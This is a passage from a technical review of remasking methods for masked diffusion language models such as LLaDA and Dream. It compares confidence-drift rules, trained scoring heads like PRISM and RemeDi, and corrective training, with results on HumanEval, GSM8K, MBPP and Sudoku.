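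| Eight lowest current scores per block | 43.29% | 64.0 | 3.88% | 77.0% | 64.0 | 4.31% |
| Top choice has changed | 43.29% | 3.9 | 36.02% | 76.8% | 3.8 | 32.05% |
| Positive drift | 43.90% | 51.6 | 3.72% | 77.4% | 57.2 | 3.20% |

Drift did best on both sets, which suggests that the old score is useful as a baseline even though it is a poor guide by itself. The margins are very small, though. The model solved one more HumanEval problem with drift than with the better of the two rules based on current scores, a difference of 0.61 points. On GSM8K, it solved two more.

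Drift gained slightly more than the rule that reopens the eight lowest scores, while changing fewer tokens. It changed about 1.9 per HumanEval answer and 1.8 per GSM8K answer, compared with about 2.5 and 2.8. But the lowest-score rules always reopen six or eight tokens per block, whereas drift can reopen none in a sound block and many in a bad one. A fixed threshold on current confidence would also let the number vary, but the comparison did not include one.

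There is firmer evidence that CoDR as a whole improves on its base samplers. Wu and colleagues averaged the gains over HumanEval, MBPP, MATH-500 and the full GSM8K set, then estimated the uncertainty by resampling those problems 10,000 times.

| Base sampler for LLaDA | Average gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One token per step | 0.85 | 0.12 to 1.65 |
| Fast-dLLM | 1.06 | 0.33 to 1.84 |
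| EB-Sampler, which limits the total uncertainty of the tokens it fills together | 1.44 | 0.63 to 2.33 |

These intervals compare CoDR with no remasking. They say nothing about whether drift beats current confidence.

Adding CoDR to Fast-dLLM raised the number of passes on HumanEval from 79 to 113 and the time per answer from 4.4 to 6.4 seconds. Checking after every second block gave the same HumanEval accuracy in 97 passes. When Wu and colleagues varied Fast-dLLM's threshold so that it used more passes, its accuracy never exceeded the original on either set, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain.

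Raising k hides fewer tokens in each pass and brings the scores closer to leave-one-out confidence, but it did not improve accuracy. With k = 2, 4 and 8, accuracy was 43.9%, 43.3% and 42.1% on HumanEval and 77.4%, 77.2% and 76.4% on GSM8K, respectively. The differences are too small to show that hiding more tokens per pass is better, but they do suggest that imprecise scores were not what limited CoDR's accuracy.

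### Most remasked tokens come back unchanged

A positive drift is a weak sign that a particular token is wrong. Only 3% to 4% of the tokens that CoDR remasked changed when refilled. The default rule remasks a token after even a tiny fall in confidence, and most of the falls were tiny. On GSM8K, the median drift was below 0.01 for tokens that stayed the same and about 0.2 for those that changed.

Wu and colleagues sorted the tokens with positive drift into five equal groups.

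| Group, from lowest to highest drift | Changed on HumanEval | Changed on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 2 | 0.13% | 0.21% |
| 3 | 0.26% | 0.58% |
| 4 | 4.04% | 3.81% |
| 5 | 16.18% | 14.08% |

The ranking is informative, since nearly all the changes fall in the top two groups. Even in the top group, about 85% of the tokens stayed the same after remasking. Raising the drift threshold from 0 to 0.3 would skip most of the remasking that leaves tokens unchanged. It cut the passes on HumanEval from 113 to 99, but solved one fewer HumanEval problem and two fewer GSM8K problems.

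The rule that reopens a token only when the network's top choice has changed was much more selective, but about two-thirds of the tokens it reopened also came back unchanged. This is probably a side effect of masking in groups. The network ranked another token first while half of the filled text was hidden, then returned to the original once the neighbouring tokens were back in the input.

Changing a token can fix an error or introduce one. On the 500 GSM8K problems, CoDR turned 13 wrong answers into right ones and 6 right answers into wrong ones. In one success, the base sampler had divided 1,764 eggs by 12 and written 142 dozen, which CoDR corrected to 147. In a MATH-500 problem, the base sampler had correctly written that there are 2,002 ways to choose 5 people from 14, but CoDR changed the number to 1,002.

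An answer's largest drift was typically higher when CoDR changed the result, whether for better or worse. The median was 0.73 for answers CoDR corrected and 0.63 for answers it made wrong, compared with 0.53 for answers that stayed wrong and 0.40 for those that stayed right. Wu and colleagues treat drift as a sign of instability and say it is not a calibrated probability of error. They didn't label individual tokens as right or wrong, so their results don't show drift's precision or recall as an error flag.

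### Comparison with a tuned sampler that never remasks

The papers that introduced WINO and COVER compared them mainly with samplers that fill a fixed number of tokens per step. WINO and COVER remask tokens, but they also fill a variable number per step, which saves passes on its own. Frković and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing WINO, Saber and COVER with Fast-dLLM. They tested the samplers on GSM8K, MATH-500, HumanEval and MBPP, using LLaDA and Dream, another open masked diffusion model, which has 7 billion parameters. Each sampler generated 256 tokens in blocks of 32, the common setting, or 128, the setting in the WINO paper. The researchers ran each sampler at several speeds and compared the best accuracies.

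| Average difference from Fast-dLLM, in points | LLaDA, blocks of 32 | Dream, blocks of 32 | LLaDA, blocks of 128 | Dream, blocks of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WINO | +0.4 | +0.5 | +1.3 | +1.5 |
| COVER | −0.7 | +0.8 | +0.8 | −5.7 |

With blocks of 32, WINO's gains are small compared with the sampling error of the tests. Saber matched Fast-dLLM on Dream with blocks of 32 and was slightly behind it on both models with blocks of 128. COVER's large loss on Dream includes drops of more than 10 points on GSM8K and nearly 5 on HumanEval. The COVER paper had tested Dream only with blocks of 32.

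WINO gained more with long blocks, but its best average with blocks of 128 was still below Fast-dLLM's with blocks of 32. Fast-dLLM itself does worse with blocks of 128, partly because the model becomes confident about end-of-text markers too early, and WINO recovers only some of that loss.

On most of the tasks, all three remasking methods also took longer than Fast-dLLM to reach their best accuracy. At the same filling threshold, WINO took up to 1.3 times as long as Fast-dLLM with blocks of 32 tokens and up to 1.7 times as long with blocks of 128, because its row of shadow masks grows with the block.

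Exact leave-one-out scores did no better than shadow scores, so a better approximation would probably not change this result. When WINO remasked a token, the model usually predicted the same token again, which suggests that the model's predictions are the limiting factor.

Random sampling gives remasking more errors to correct. In the tests above, the samplers always took the most probable token. When Frković and colleagues instead sampled tokens from LLaDA at a temperature of 0.8, WINO raised the average share of problems solved on the first attempt by about 2.6 points. The benefit shrank to 0.7 points when the model had 64 attempts at each problem and needed only one to succeed. WINO makes the attempts more alike. On MATH-500, the positions it remasked had an average entropy of 1.15 when the sampler first filled them and 0.43 when it last filled them, so the final choices were much less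 varied than the first ones.

Remasking helped most with dUltra, a fast sampler that uses learned probabilities to choose at random which positions to fill at each step. WINO's remasking rule raised dUltra's accuracy by an average of 3.2 points, with about two extra passes. Riskier samplers leave more errors that rescoring can find and the model can fix.

### Two different results for CoRe

The same dependence on the sampler probably explains most of the conflict between results for CoRe. Zhai and colleagues report that it raised LLaDA's accuracy on MBPP by 9.2 points, from 15.6% to 24.8%, a gain of 46 problems out of 500. When Wu and colleagues tested CoRe as a comparison for CoDR, using a very different set-up, it gained 0.2 points on MBPP and lost 3 on HumanEval.

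| | Zhai and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Version of LLaDA | Base model | Trained to follow instructions |
| Worked examples in the MBPP prompt | 3 | 0 |
| Length of the answer | 512 tokens | 256 tokens |
| Tokens filled per step | 4 | 1 |
| Block length | 512 | 32 |
| Tokens masked in each check | 32 | 4 |
| MBPP, without and with CoRe | 15.6%, 24.8% | 39.2%, 39.4% |
| HumanEval, without and with CoRe | 12.2%, 17.1% | 41.5%, 38.4% |

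Wu and colleagues chose to mask only 4 tokens because 32 would hide almost everything in a 32-token block. They also tried CoRe with a single long block and 32 masked tokens, closer to the original settings, and it did worse on three of the four tasks. Accuracy on GSM8K was 53.6%, compared with 72.3% in short blocks. They developed a competing method and may have tuned CoRe less carefully than their own, but the smaller number of masked tokens alone doesn't explain CoRe's weak result.

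In Zhai and colleagues' set-up, CoRe's gain on MBPP is too large to be chance, and their controls show that the choice of tokens matters. With the same number of passes, revising random tokens gave 16.6% accuracy, and revising the tokens with the smallest margins gave 17.4%. Those margins are computed with the tokens still in the input, so CoRe's lead over this second control is further evidence that masking a token before scoring it helps. Using the eight extra passes for ordinary generation gave 15.4%, and ReMDM-conf, which relies on stored confidence, gave 15.2%. With a different rule for choosing which positions to fill, ReMDM-conf lowered accuracy from 21.2% to 14.8%, while CoRe raised it to 29.6%.

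CoRe's largest reported gain starts from a low baseline and recovers part of the accuracy that LLaDA loses when it fills four tokens per step across one long block. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, the same base model, also with three worked examples and 512-token answers, solved 39.8% of MBPP in 512 passes when it filled one token per step in blocks of 64 and never remasked. COVER reached 41.0% in 94 passes, fewer than the 136 that CoRe used to reach 24.8%.

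## Training a model to judge tokens already in place

A score that uses the whole current text can still be poor if the network wasn't trained to produce it. Visible-token confidence, the fresh score that takes the least compute, has this problem because the standard training loss counts only masked positions. If a program in the training data contains "range(2, n - 1)" and the "n" stays visible, the network can give "n" any probability at that position without penalty. Every visible token in a training text is also the original one, so the network is never trained to give a wrong visible token a low probability.

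### The Code Revision Benchmark

Zhang and colleagues measured the result on the Code Revision Benchmark, their set of programs with planted errors. The programs come from HumanEval, MBPP and versions of both with more tests. The errors are of three types, shown here in a function that checks whether n is prime.

| Type | Source of the replacement | Original | With the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | A fixed list of 12 operators | n % k == 0 | n % k != 0 |
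| Identifier | Another name in the same function | range(2, n - 1) | range(2, k - 1) |
| Literal | Another number in the same function | n < 2 | n < 0 |

The replacement always has as many tokens as the original, since remasking can overwrite positions but can't add or delete them. Some swaps are harmless, such as "<=" for "<" where the two sides are never equal, so the benchmark includes only programs that fail their tests. In one set with a single swap per program, this rule removed 365 programs and left 3,213.

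They then ran three models on the complete programs and recorded each token's visible-token confidence. Open-dCoder is a small code model with 0.5 billion parameters. The gap is the average confidence of the correct tokens minus that of the wrong ones. The results are for programs with one wrong token.

| Model | Gap | Error has the lowest confidence | Error is among the five lowest | Programs repaired in one step |
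|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B | 0.578 | 9.4% | 59.0% | 77.6% |
| LLaDA-8B | 0.235 | 17.8% | 77.0% | 55.2% |
| Open-dCoder-0.5B | 0.106 | 14.7% | 50.9% | 14.3% |

Dream has by far the largest gap but is the least likely to rank the error lowest. An average can hide this because a few correct tokens with very low scores barely change it. Suppose a program has 100 correct tokens, of which 90 score 0.97 and ten score 0.10, and one wrong token that scores 0.305. The correct tokens average 0.883, so the gap is 0.578, the same as Dream's. But ten correct tokens score lower than the error, so it is not among the five lowest.

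Dream still repairs the most programs because the repair rule doesn't depend on how tokens rank by confidence. The rule remasks and refills every token at or below a fixed threshold, so an error only needs a confidence of 0.9 or less to be remasked. In the example, the rule would remask the error along with ten correct tokens, and the result would depend on whether the model restored those ten. Repeating the step can make the results worse, and after four steps the share of programs Dream repaired had fallen to 73.2%.

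Unfamiliarity with other people's code can't be the main reason the models do badly. Zhang and colleagues tested this by collecting HumanEval programs that each model had written correctly and replacing one token in each program. One step of remasking repaired 55.0% of these programs for LLaDA, 52.8% for Dream and 20.3% for Open-dCoder.

### Corrective training

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to put wrong tokens into the training text and compute a loss on them. They mask part of the text as usual, then replace each remaining token with a random wrong one with probability 0.1. If z is the resulting text and xᵢ is the original token at position i, the loss is

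(mean of −log p(xᵢ ∣ z) over masked positions) + 0.1 × (mean of −log p(xᵢ ∣ z) over replaced positions)

If "k" has replaced "n" in the prime-number function, the second term raises the probability of "n" at that position, which lowers the probability of "k". The method needs no extra parameters or passes.

Every visible token that enters this loss is wrong, so the loss only pushes the probability of visible tokens down. The network could therefore reduce the loss by giving all visible tokens a low probability, including correct ones. After this training, LLaDA still gave correct tokens an average probability of 0.969, compared with 0.192 for planted errors. Its top candidate at the wrong positions had an average probability of 0.866, so the network had become confident in a different token there rather than unsure.

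Zhang and colleagues also tried adding a loss on the correct visible tokens, which rewards the network for repeating its input. In a test with Open-dCoder, the share of programs in which no token fell to the remasking threshold rose from 44% to 53% with this loss, so the model missed more errors. After four steps, it had repaired 18.2% of programs with the extra loss and 20.5% without it. The difference is modest and comes from one training run with the loss and one without.

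In the main comparison, each model was trained on code for another 2,000 steps, with and without the corrective term. Everything else was the same.

| Model | Further training | Error has the lowest confidence | Repaired in one step | Repaired in four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-dCoder-0.5B | None | 14.7% | 14.3% | 25.1% |
| Open-dCoder-0.5B | Standard | 14.0% | 13.7% | 23.7% |
| Open-dCoder-0.5B | Corrective | 22.8% | 18.8% | 28.6% |
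| LLaDA-8B | None | 17.3% | 55.1% | 59.5% |
| LLaDA-8B | Standard | 39.3% | 60.0% | 60.9% |
| LLaDA-8B | Corrective | 69.1% | 72.5% | 62.3% |

The small model's advantage held up across three runs each of corrective and standard training. LLaDA's advantage nearly disappeared after four steps, mostly because the correctively trained model had learned to open code with a formatting marker, which caused the scoring rule to treat many programs as empty on one of the four problem sets. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the training on a public set of code, corrective training repaired 74.1% of programs in one step and 72.6% in four, compared with 57.6% and 59.0% for standard training.

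A model's own mistakes are usually more plausible than random replacements, which are often absurd. A harder test therefore drew the planted errors from the base model's five most probable candidates. Corrective training kept 85% of its advantage over standard training in ranking the error among the six lowest-scoring tokens, but only about half of its advantage in ranking it lowest.

Better error detection did not make LLaDA better at writing programs from scratch. On HumanEval+, which adds tests to HumanEval, the original model solved 28.0% of problems. After further training on the public code, it solved 12.8% with the standard loss and 9.1% with the corrective one, though the difference between the two losses could be chance. No version of the training noticeably helped the models repair their own failed programs, which differed from the reference solutions by a median of 59 tokens. When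 an error is planted, nearly all the surrounding code stays intact and can serve as evidence, but this is often not true of a failed program.

Results were better for a 16-billion-parameter model on *ParallelBench* tasks that have many acceptable answers. With remasking, the average score was 0.62 after corrective training, 0.45 after standard training and 0.56 without further training.

The separation is largest in Sudoku. Zhang and colleagues trained a 37-million-parameter model from scratch on 36,000 puzzles, once with each loss, then replaced 10% of the digits in test boards with random wrong ones. With standard training, the average confidence of correct digits was 8.2 times that of wrong ones. With corrective training, the ratio was above 10,000, and it stayed above 160 when 30% of the digits were wrong. However, the test errors were the same kind the model had trained on. As with Dream's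 gap, a ratio of averages is also weak evidence of how well confidence ranks wrong digits below correct ones.

### PRISM's training signal

PRISM, the scorer from Kim and colleagues, learns from mistakes the model makes itself. It adds a small network, called a head, that turns the main network's internal state at each position into a score between 0 and 1. A training example takes four steps:

1. Mask some tokens of a real text x. Call the result z.
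2. Choose a masked position i and let the model fill it with a token drawn from its own distribution. Call the result y.
3. Run the network on y, with the new token visible, and read the head's score g at position i.
4. Set the label b to 1 if the new token matches the original and to 0 if it doesn't, and train the head to reduce −b log g − (1 − b) log(1 − g).

The best possible score turns out to be the token's leave-one-out confidence under the true distribution of texts. To see why, fix a filled-in text y and a position i. Only one masked text could have led to it, namely y with position i masked again, which is y₋ᵢ. The model chose its token using y₋ᵢ alone, so the choice carries no further information about the original. The label is therefore 1 with probability

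q = p(xᵢ = yᵢ ∣ y₋ᵢ)

The expected loss is −q log g − (1 − q) log(1 − g). Its derivative with respect to g is −q/g + (1 − q)/(1 − g), which is zero only when g = q.

In the earlier example, "eat" had a leave-one-out confidence of 0.01 before "a water bottle". If the model filled that gap with "eat" in 100 training examples, the original word would be "eat" in about one of them, so the head should learn a score of 0.01. The head can then score every token in the text in a single pass, with "eat" still in the input.

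The model that fills the gaps affects which examples the head trains on, but not the correct score for each one. If the head were instead trained to copy the model's leave-one-out confidence, it would also copy the model's errors.

Kim and colleagues fill several positions at once to save computation, which changes the head's training target. In the earlier example, two Sudoku cells need a 3 and a 7. If the model fills both cells in one step, each digit has a 0.5 chance of matching the original board, whether or not the two digits clash. The best score the head can learn from these examples is therefore 0.5 for valid pairs and clashes alike, the same as the stored confidence. Examples that mask only one of the two cells raise the score of valid pairs, so the head can still separate them from clashes, but less sharply than exact leave-one-out confidence would. Kim and colleagues filled 4 positions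 at a time for Sudoku, 8 for LLaDA and 32 for web text. When they held the total number of fills constant on web text, filling fewer at a time led to better writing.

### How well PRISM works

For Sudoku, Kim and colleagues used 48,000 training puzzles, 2,000 test puzzles and a model with 28.6 million parameters. They first trained the model in the standard way, going through the training puzzles about 530 times. They then added a head with 0.13 million parameters, and within a few more rounds of training the sampler solved more puzzles than it did with no remasking, random remasking or stored confidence. On one board they show, which has three wrong digits, the head gave low scores to all three and about 0.99 to nearly all the other cells.

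They also checked the scores on web text, using a model with 170 million parameters. They grouped tokens by the head's score and compared each group's scores with the probabilities the model gave the same tokens when each was masked on its own. The two agreed closely, so the head can replace many separate passes. The check does not show how often the tokens were right, because it compared the scores only with the model's own leave-one-out confidence.

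Applying PRISM to LLaDA meant training about 250 million added parameters on 100,000 coding examples, which took 30 hours on 12 H100 processors. The model then solved 28.0%, 39.0% and 42.7% of HumanEval problems in 256, 512 and 1,024 steps, compared with 26.2%, 34.8% and 42.5% for random remasking. On MBPP, PRISM was ahead at 256 and 512 steps and slightly behind at 1,024. The trained score seems to help most when the sampler fills many tokens per step and has few chances to fix the resulting clashes between tokens.

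PRISM fixed 19 of the 26 syntax errors that LLaDA made on HumanEval. In one program, LLaDA wrote "elif:" with no condition, and PRISM changed it to "else:". Errors like this suit the method because the surrounding code leaves few valid options.

The head can also score another model's text, since the correct score depends on the text, not on which model wrote it. Kim and colleagues had the original LLaDA write programs while the PRISM-trained version selected which tokens to remask, and the share of HumanEval problems solved rose from 23.2% to 34.1%.

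### Where PRISM's score misleads

Even a perfect leave-one-out score is low for a valid token if many other tokens would also fit, such as "school" in "I went to school". Kim and colleagues tested a correction that multiplies the token's probability by exp(H), where H is the entropy of the network's distribution at that position. If 20 destinations are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.05 and exp(H) is 20, so the adjusted score is 1. If "a" has a probability of 0.01 and "an" has 0.99, exp(H) is about 1.06, so the adjusted score of "a" stays near 0.01.

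This correction requires the whole distribution, so the network has to learn a probability for every vocabulary entry instead of a single number. That took about twice as much training on web text. MAUVE, which measures similarity to human writing, then rose from 0.132 to 0.195 with 64 steps and from 0.510 to 0.520 with 1,024.

PRISM also misses errors in reasoning that extend over many tokens. One HumanEval problem gives musical notes as symbols, some of them two characters long, such as "o|". LLaDA wrote a loop that reads one character at a time, so it could never recognise the two-character symbols. The loop is ordinary Python whose tokens all fit together, and PRISM left the program unchanged.

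In another case, PRISM broke a correct program. LLaDA's program sorted a list and then took numbers alternately from its two ends. PRISM rewrote it to search for the smallest and largest numbers each time, and the new version fails when it looks for the largest number in an empty list. The original was unusual, and a score based on what programmers typically write can't distinguish unusual code from wrong code.

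Zhang and colleagues tested PRISM on their planted errors, using their own implementation for Open-dCoder. PRISM's head ranked the error lowest in only 11.1% of programs, compared with 14.7% for the untrained model's visible-token confidence and 22.8% for corrective training. The comparison is unfavourable to PRISM because its head was trained on fresh tokens in partly masked texts, whereas the test used complete programs with errors introduced from outside. PRISM's training run also used much larger learning rates, which the comparison did not control for.

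### Random errors and the model's own errors

*Don't Settle Too Early* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces RemeDi, a model with a second stack of network layers that scores every position. Training masks a share t of the tokens, with t varying between 0 and 1, and replaces a share 0.4 × t(1 − t) of the rest with random ones. At t = 0.5, half the tokens are masked and 5% are replaced. The target score is 1 for an untouched token, 0 for a replaced one and, for a masked position, the probability the model currently gives the original token.

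When RemeDi generates text, it ranks all positions by score at each step and keeps a growing number of the highest-ranked ones visible. If a visible position drops out of this group, the sampler remasks it. In one example, RemeDi wrote "left for the pies", remasked "left" and replaced it with "used".

Random replacements set a low standard for what looks correct. Let q be the probability that the visible token is the original, judging only from the rest of the input. Let ρ be the share of visible tokens that are random replacements, and V the vocabulary size. By Bayes' rule, the best score is

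(1 − ρ)q / [(1 − ρ)q + ρ(1 − q)/(V − 1)]

With ρ = 0.1 and V = 100,000, a token with q = 0.01, such as "eat" before "a water bottle", should score 0.9999. A random replacement would almost never be this plausible, so the token is probably original. The score falls to 0.5 only when q is about one in a million. The formula ranks tokens in the same order as q, but it gives all except the most improbable tokens scores close to 1. Small errors in the learned scores can then change the ranking, and a fixed threshold will miss most plausible mistakes.

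RemeDi's second training stage may make up for some of this. The model generates complete answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the final answer is right or, for open-ended questions, when a separate model rates it highly. After this stage, the scores reflect which remasking choices led to good answers and no longer estimate a probability of being correct.

RemeDi solved 71.3% of HumanEval problems after the first stage and 73.2% after the second, compared with 45.7% for LLaDA, the model it started from. Remasking accounts for less than half of that gain. When Huang and colleagues trained two models on the same data, the one with the remasking objective solved 50.0% of HumanEval problems and the one without it solved 48.2%. On MATH-500, the figures were 42.7% and 40.1%. RemeDi remasks more on harder problems: it remasks about 9 tokens per 32-token block at the two easiest levels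 of MATH-500 and about 14 at the two hardest. Its accuracy still falls from 86% at the easiest level to 19% at the hardest.

*BackPlay* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a head on the model's own errors and leaves the model unchanged. To target stale choices, the method takes a partly masked text, masks many more of its tokens, and has the model predict some of them from this sparser version. It then puts the most confident predictions into the fuller text and trains the head to tell which ones match the original.

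They compared BackPlay with three alternatives on GSM8K, with LLaDA filling four tokens per step.

| Remasking rule | Accuracy | Average forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 39.8 |
| Head trained on random replacements | 58.4% | 40.5 |
| Random choice of tokens | 63.1% | 58.7 |
| BackPlay | 67.5% | 50.4 |

The head trained on random replacements used hardly any extra passes, which suggests it seldom flagged anything, as the formula predicts for a fixed threshold. Random remasking did better than this head but needed more passes than BackPlay. Extra computation doesn't explain BackPlay's lead, because filling three tokens per step without remasking reached only 61.3% in 52.3 passes.

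These comparisons show that training on the model's own errors helps, but they don't isolate the effect of drawing those errors from much sparser text. Liu and colleagues did not test PRISM or RemeDi under the same conditions. The gain also shrinks when the model generates fewer tokens per step. At one token per step, BackPlay raised accuracy from 75.4% to 76.7% but increased the number of passes from 160 to 246.

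Leaving the model unchanged while training the head may also give slightly higher accuracy. In a one-billion-parameter model, training the generator and the head together lowered GSM8K accuracy without remasking from 61.3% to 60.6%. With remasking, accuracy was 62.6% after joint training and 63.5% after training the head alone. Both differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

The table compares the four training methods, with the closest available comparison for each.

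| Method | Wrong tokens in training | What the network learns to predict | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective training | Random | The original token | 72.5% of planted errors repaired by LLaDA in one step, against 60.0% with standard training |
| PRISM | The model's own, from the same masked text | Whether the token matches the original | 39.0% on HumanEval in 512 steps, against 34.8% with random remasking |
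| RemeDi, first stage | Random | Whether the token is untouched | 50.0% on HumanEval, against 48.2% with ordinary training on the same data |
| BackPlay | The model's own, from a sparser text | Whether the token matches the original | 67.5% on GSM8K at four tokens per step, against 63.1% with random remasking |

Other work from 2026 also trains on the model's own errors. *Learn from Your Mistakes* trains one network both to fill masks and to correct complete texts that it has filled in itself. *Revise, Don't Freeze* trains the model's confidence in visible tokens on self-generated errors. Its sampler uses that confidence when it rebuilds the partial state at every step, keeping only the positions with the highest confidence.

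### Changing how the sampler uses the score

A good score can still lead to poor text if the sampler uses it badly. *NAVIRA* (Fomenko, Kryzhanovskiy and colleagues, 2026) keeps PRISM's trained score and changes only the sampler. PRISM uses one forward pass both to find doubtful tokens and to compute the probabilities for filling other positions. If it remasks "Thames", the words it fills in during the same step still depend on "Thames". NAVIRA masks the doubtful tokens after the first pass, then runs the network again on the masked text to fill positions.

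PRISM always remasks the lowest-scoring tokens, so it also tends to choose the same positions repeatedly. Fomenko and colleagues point out that a rare but valid word can score low every time, so the sampler keeps removing it and the text drifts towards common words. NAVIRA instead chooses positions at random, with weights proportional to exp(−s/τ), where s is the head's raw score before conversion to a probability. A lower temperature τ favours low scores more strongly. If two tokens have raw scores of −1 and 4, the first is about 22,000 times as likely to be drawn at τ = 0.5 but only 2.7 times as likely at τ = 5. NAVIRA raises the temperature as generation proceeds.

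They tested these changes on the 170-million-parameter web-text model. Perplexity measures how surprising the text is to a much larger language model, so low values suggest fluent writing. Repetition also lowers perplexity, so they measured entropy too, which is higher when the tokens are more varied. Every method had the same number of forward passes, so NAVIRA had half as many steps.

| Method | Perplexity, 128 passes | Entropy, 128 passes | Perplexity, 1,024 passes | Entropy, 1,024 passes |
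|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 25.75 | 5.17 | 7.59 | 4.75 |
| Two passes, lowest scores | 12.22 | 4.93 | 1.94 | 2.91 |
| Two passes, random choice with rising temperature | 19.34 | 5.20 | 2.69 | 3.30 |

With 128 passes, the random version of NAVIRA had lower perplexity than PRISM and slightly more variety. With 1,024, both versions of NAVIRA lost much of their variety, and a perplexity as low as 1.94 is a sign of heavy repetition. A language model also rated the texts from 1 to 10. The version that always remasks the lowest-scoring tokens got 3.32 with 128 passes and 2.77 with 1,024, random choice with a different temperature schedule got 3.52 and 3.66, and PRISM got 3.29 and 3.13. All these ratings are low, and the tests did not cover code, mathematics or any task with a prompt.

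## When a located error comes back

Remasking an error helps only if the model then generates a different token, and often it generates the same one again. One possible reason is that text generated after a mistake tends to be consistent with it. A confidence score recomputed from that text can then flag the mistake less reliably than the stored score it replaces.

### Two Sudoku cells filled in sequence

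When a sampler fills two linked Sudoku cells in one step, leave-one-out confidence shows every clash. Suppose it fills them in separate steps. The cells must hold a 3 and a 7, and the puzzle's only solution puts the 7 in the first cell. The model can't work out the order, so it gives each digit a probability of 0.5 in the first cell and draws one at random. The second digit is then certain.

| Digits written | Chance | Stored confidences | Leave-one-out confidences | Correct? |
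|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, then 3 | 0.5 | 0.5, 1 | 1, 1 | Yes |
| 3, then 7 | 0.5 | 0.5, 1 | 1, 1 | No |

The recomputed confidence of the wrong 3 is 1, because only a 3 fits next to the 7. But the model wrote the 7 to fit the 3, so the 7 is not evidence that the 3 is right. The stored confidence of 0.5 was well calibrated, since a digit drawn this way is wrong half the time. Neither score distinguishes the right board from the wrong one, but the stored score is the better warning, because a threshold of 0.6 flags the doubtful cell when applied to the stored scores and flags nothing when applied to the recomputed ones.

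### Why later text tends to support a token

The same thing happens on average with any token v that a sampler commits in a partial state z. Let R be the text the model writes afterwards. The sampler draws R with v in its input, so each possible R has probability p(R ∣ v, z). By the updating formula, this equals p(R ∣ z) × p(v ∣ z, R) / p(v ∣ z). The expected fresh confidence of v is therefore

Σ p(R ∣ v, z) × p(v ∣ z, R) = E[p(v ∣ z, R)²] / p(v ∣ z)

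The sum runs over all possible R, and E is the average over R drawn from p(R ∣ z), with v's position unfilled. The mean of p(v ∣ z, R) is then p(v ∣ z). The mean of a square is never below the square of the mean, so the expected fresh confidence is never below the stored confidence, p(v ∣ z). The expected rise is the variance of p(v ∣ z, R) divided by p(v ∣ z), which is zero only if the later text carries no information about v. For the 3, p(v ∣ z, R) is 1 or 0 with equal chance, so the mean square is 0.5, and dividing by p(v ∣ z) = 0.5 gives an expected fresh confidence of 1.

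Large falls in confidence are also rare. If a text R cuts v's confidence to a tenth or less, then p(R ∣ v, z) is at most a tenth of p(R ∣ z). The sum of p(R ∣ v, z) over all such texts is therefore at most 0.1. So a token's confidence has at most a 10% chance of falling to a tenth or less of its stored value, whether the token is right or wrong.

These results assume that the model's probabilities are consistent, meaning they all come from one joint distribution, and that the sampler draws R from them with v in place. Real samplers often break the second assumption. Parallel filling draws some tokens without v in the input, so a fresh score can expose clashes within a step. Always taking the most probable token can also lower the score. Suppose v has a probability of 0.5, and the most probable next word has a probability of 0.4 after v and 0.6 after the only alternative to v. Writing that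 word lowers v's probability to 0.4.

Networks also break the first assumption, and sometimes this is useful. DiffusionGemma changed its answer from 9 to 8 after filling in the square roots. A model with consistent probabilities would have accounted for those square roots from the start.

The fresh score is misleading when a token must match something outside the text, such as a birthplace or a puzzle's only solution. If the puzzle allowed either order, the 7 would make the 3 correct, and a fresh score of 1 would be accurate. A fresh score is also accurate for a choice between "a" and "an", which only has to fit the next word.

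*Revise, Don't Freeze* suggests that confidence in a wrong token may rise in this way as the surrounding text adapts to it. The paper tested a related idea by asking LLaDA to give its answer before its reasoning on 200 GSM8K problems. If early wrong answers distort the reasoning, this order should hurt a sampler that can't revise. LLaDA's usual sampler solved 56.0% with the answer first and 55.5% with the reasoning first, so the test found no harm. The test may have been too weak to detect any, because a masked diffusion model can fill in the reasoning before the answer even when the answer comes first in the text.

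### Wrong digits in 4 by 4 Sudoku

Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate*. They trained LLaDA briefly on worked Sudoku solutions and tested it on 190 4×4 puzzles, each with exactly one solution, so the correct digit in every cell was known. The model wrote 128 tokens of reasoning and answer in 128 steps, always taking the most probable token.

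The researchers masked one wrong digit at a time, left everything else in place and recomputed that digit's probability. The mean was 0.869 when they masked the digit right after the sampler committed it, and 0.962 when they masked it sixteen steps later. The derivation predicts a rise for text that adapts to an error. However, the two means cover different numbers of errors, so they don't follow the same digits over time.

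The first figure, 0.869, is also very high already. Later text can't explain it, because at about one token per step almost nothing had changed since the sampler chose the digit. The model either favoured the wrong digit from the start or was following a mistake in reasoning it had already written.

Oh and colleagues then tried to repair failed puzzles. A sampler with confidence-based remasking left 84 unsolved, and 77 of these had wrong answer cells that the test could reopen. The researchers used the known solution to find those cells, so detection was perfect. In some trials, they also rolled back part of the reasoning. They chose a point up to 64 steps before the sampler first filled any of the wrong cells, and reopened every reasoning token first filled from that point on.

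| What the researchers reopened | Puzzles repaired, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| All wrong answer cells | 6 |
| Those cells and some reasoning, with the best single rollback depth | 13 |
| The same, with the best depth for each puzzle | 15 |

Reopening reasoning more than doubled the repairs, which suggests that the surrounding text was causing some errors to come back. But 62 puzzles stayed wrong at every depth, so they remain wrong even in the last row, which also uses the solution to choose the depth. The sampler always took the most probable token, so it may have generated the same text again.

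The network's activations held more information about these errors than its confidence did. The table compares the AUROC of a linear probe on the activations with that of the network's top-digit probability for separating wrong cells from correct ones.

| When the researchers scored the cell | Probe | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| As the sampler first filled it | 0.866 | 0.732 |
| On the final board | 0.838 | 0.685 |

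The first row uses the stored confidence, from when the cell was still masked. In the second row, the digit was already in the input. The older score was therefore the better flag here, but the sampler could change digits between the two scores, so the rows don't cover exactly the same errors.

The researchers also measured how well each score ranked the cells within a board, using 73 final boards that had both right and wrong cells. Another probe, trained for this, averaged 0.817, while confidence averaged 0.489, no better than guessing. Confidence apparently separated hard puzzles from easy ones but didn't show which cells were wrong.

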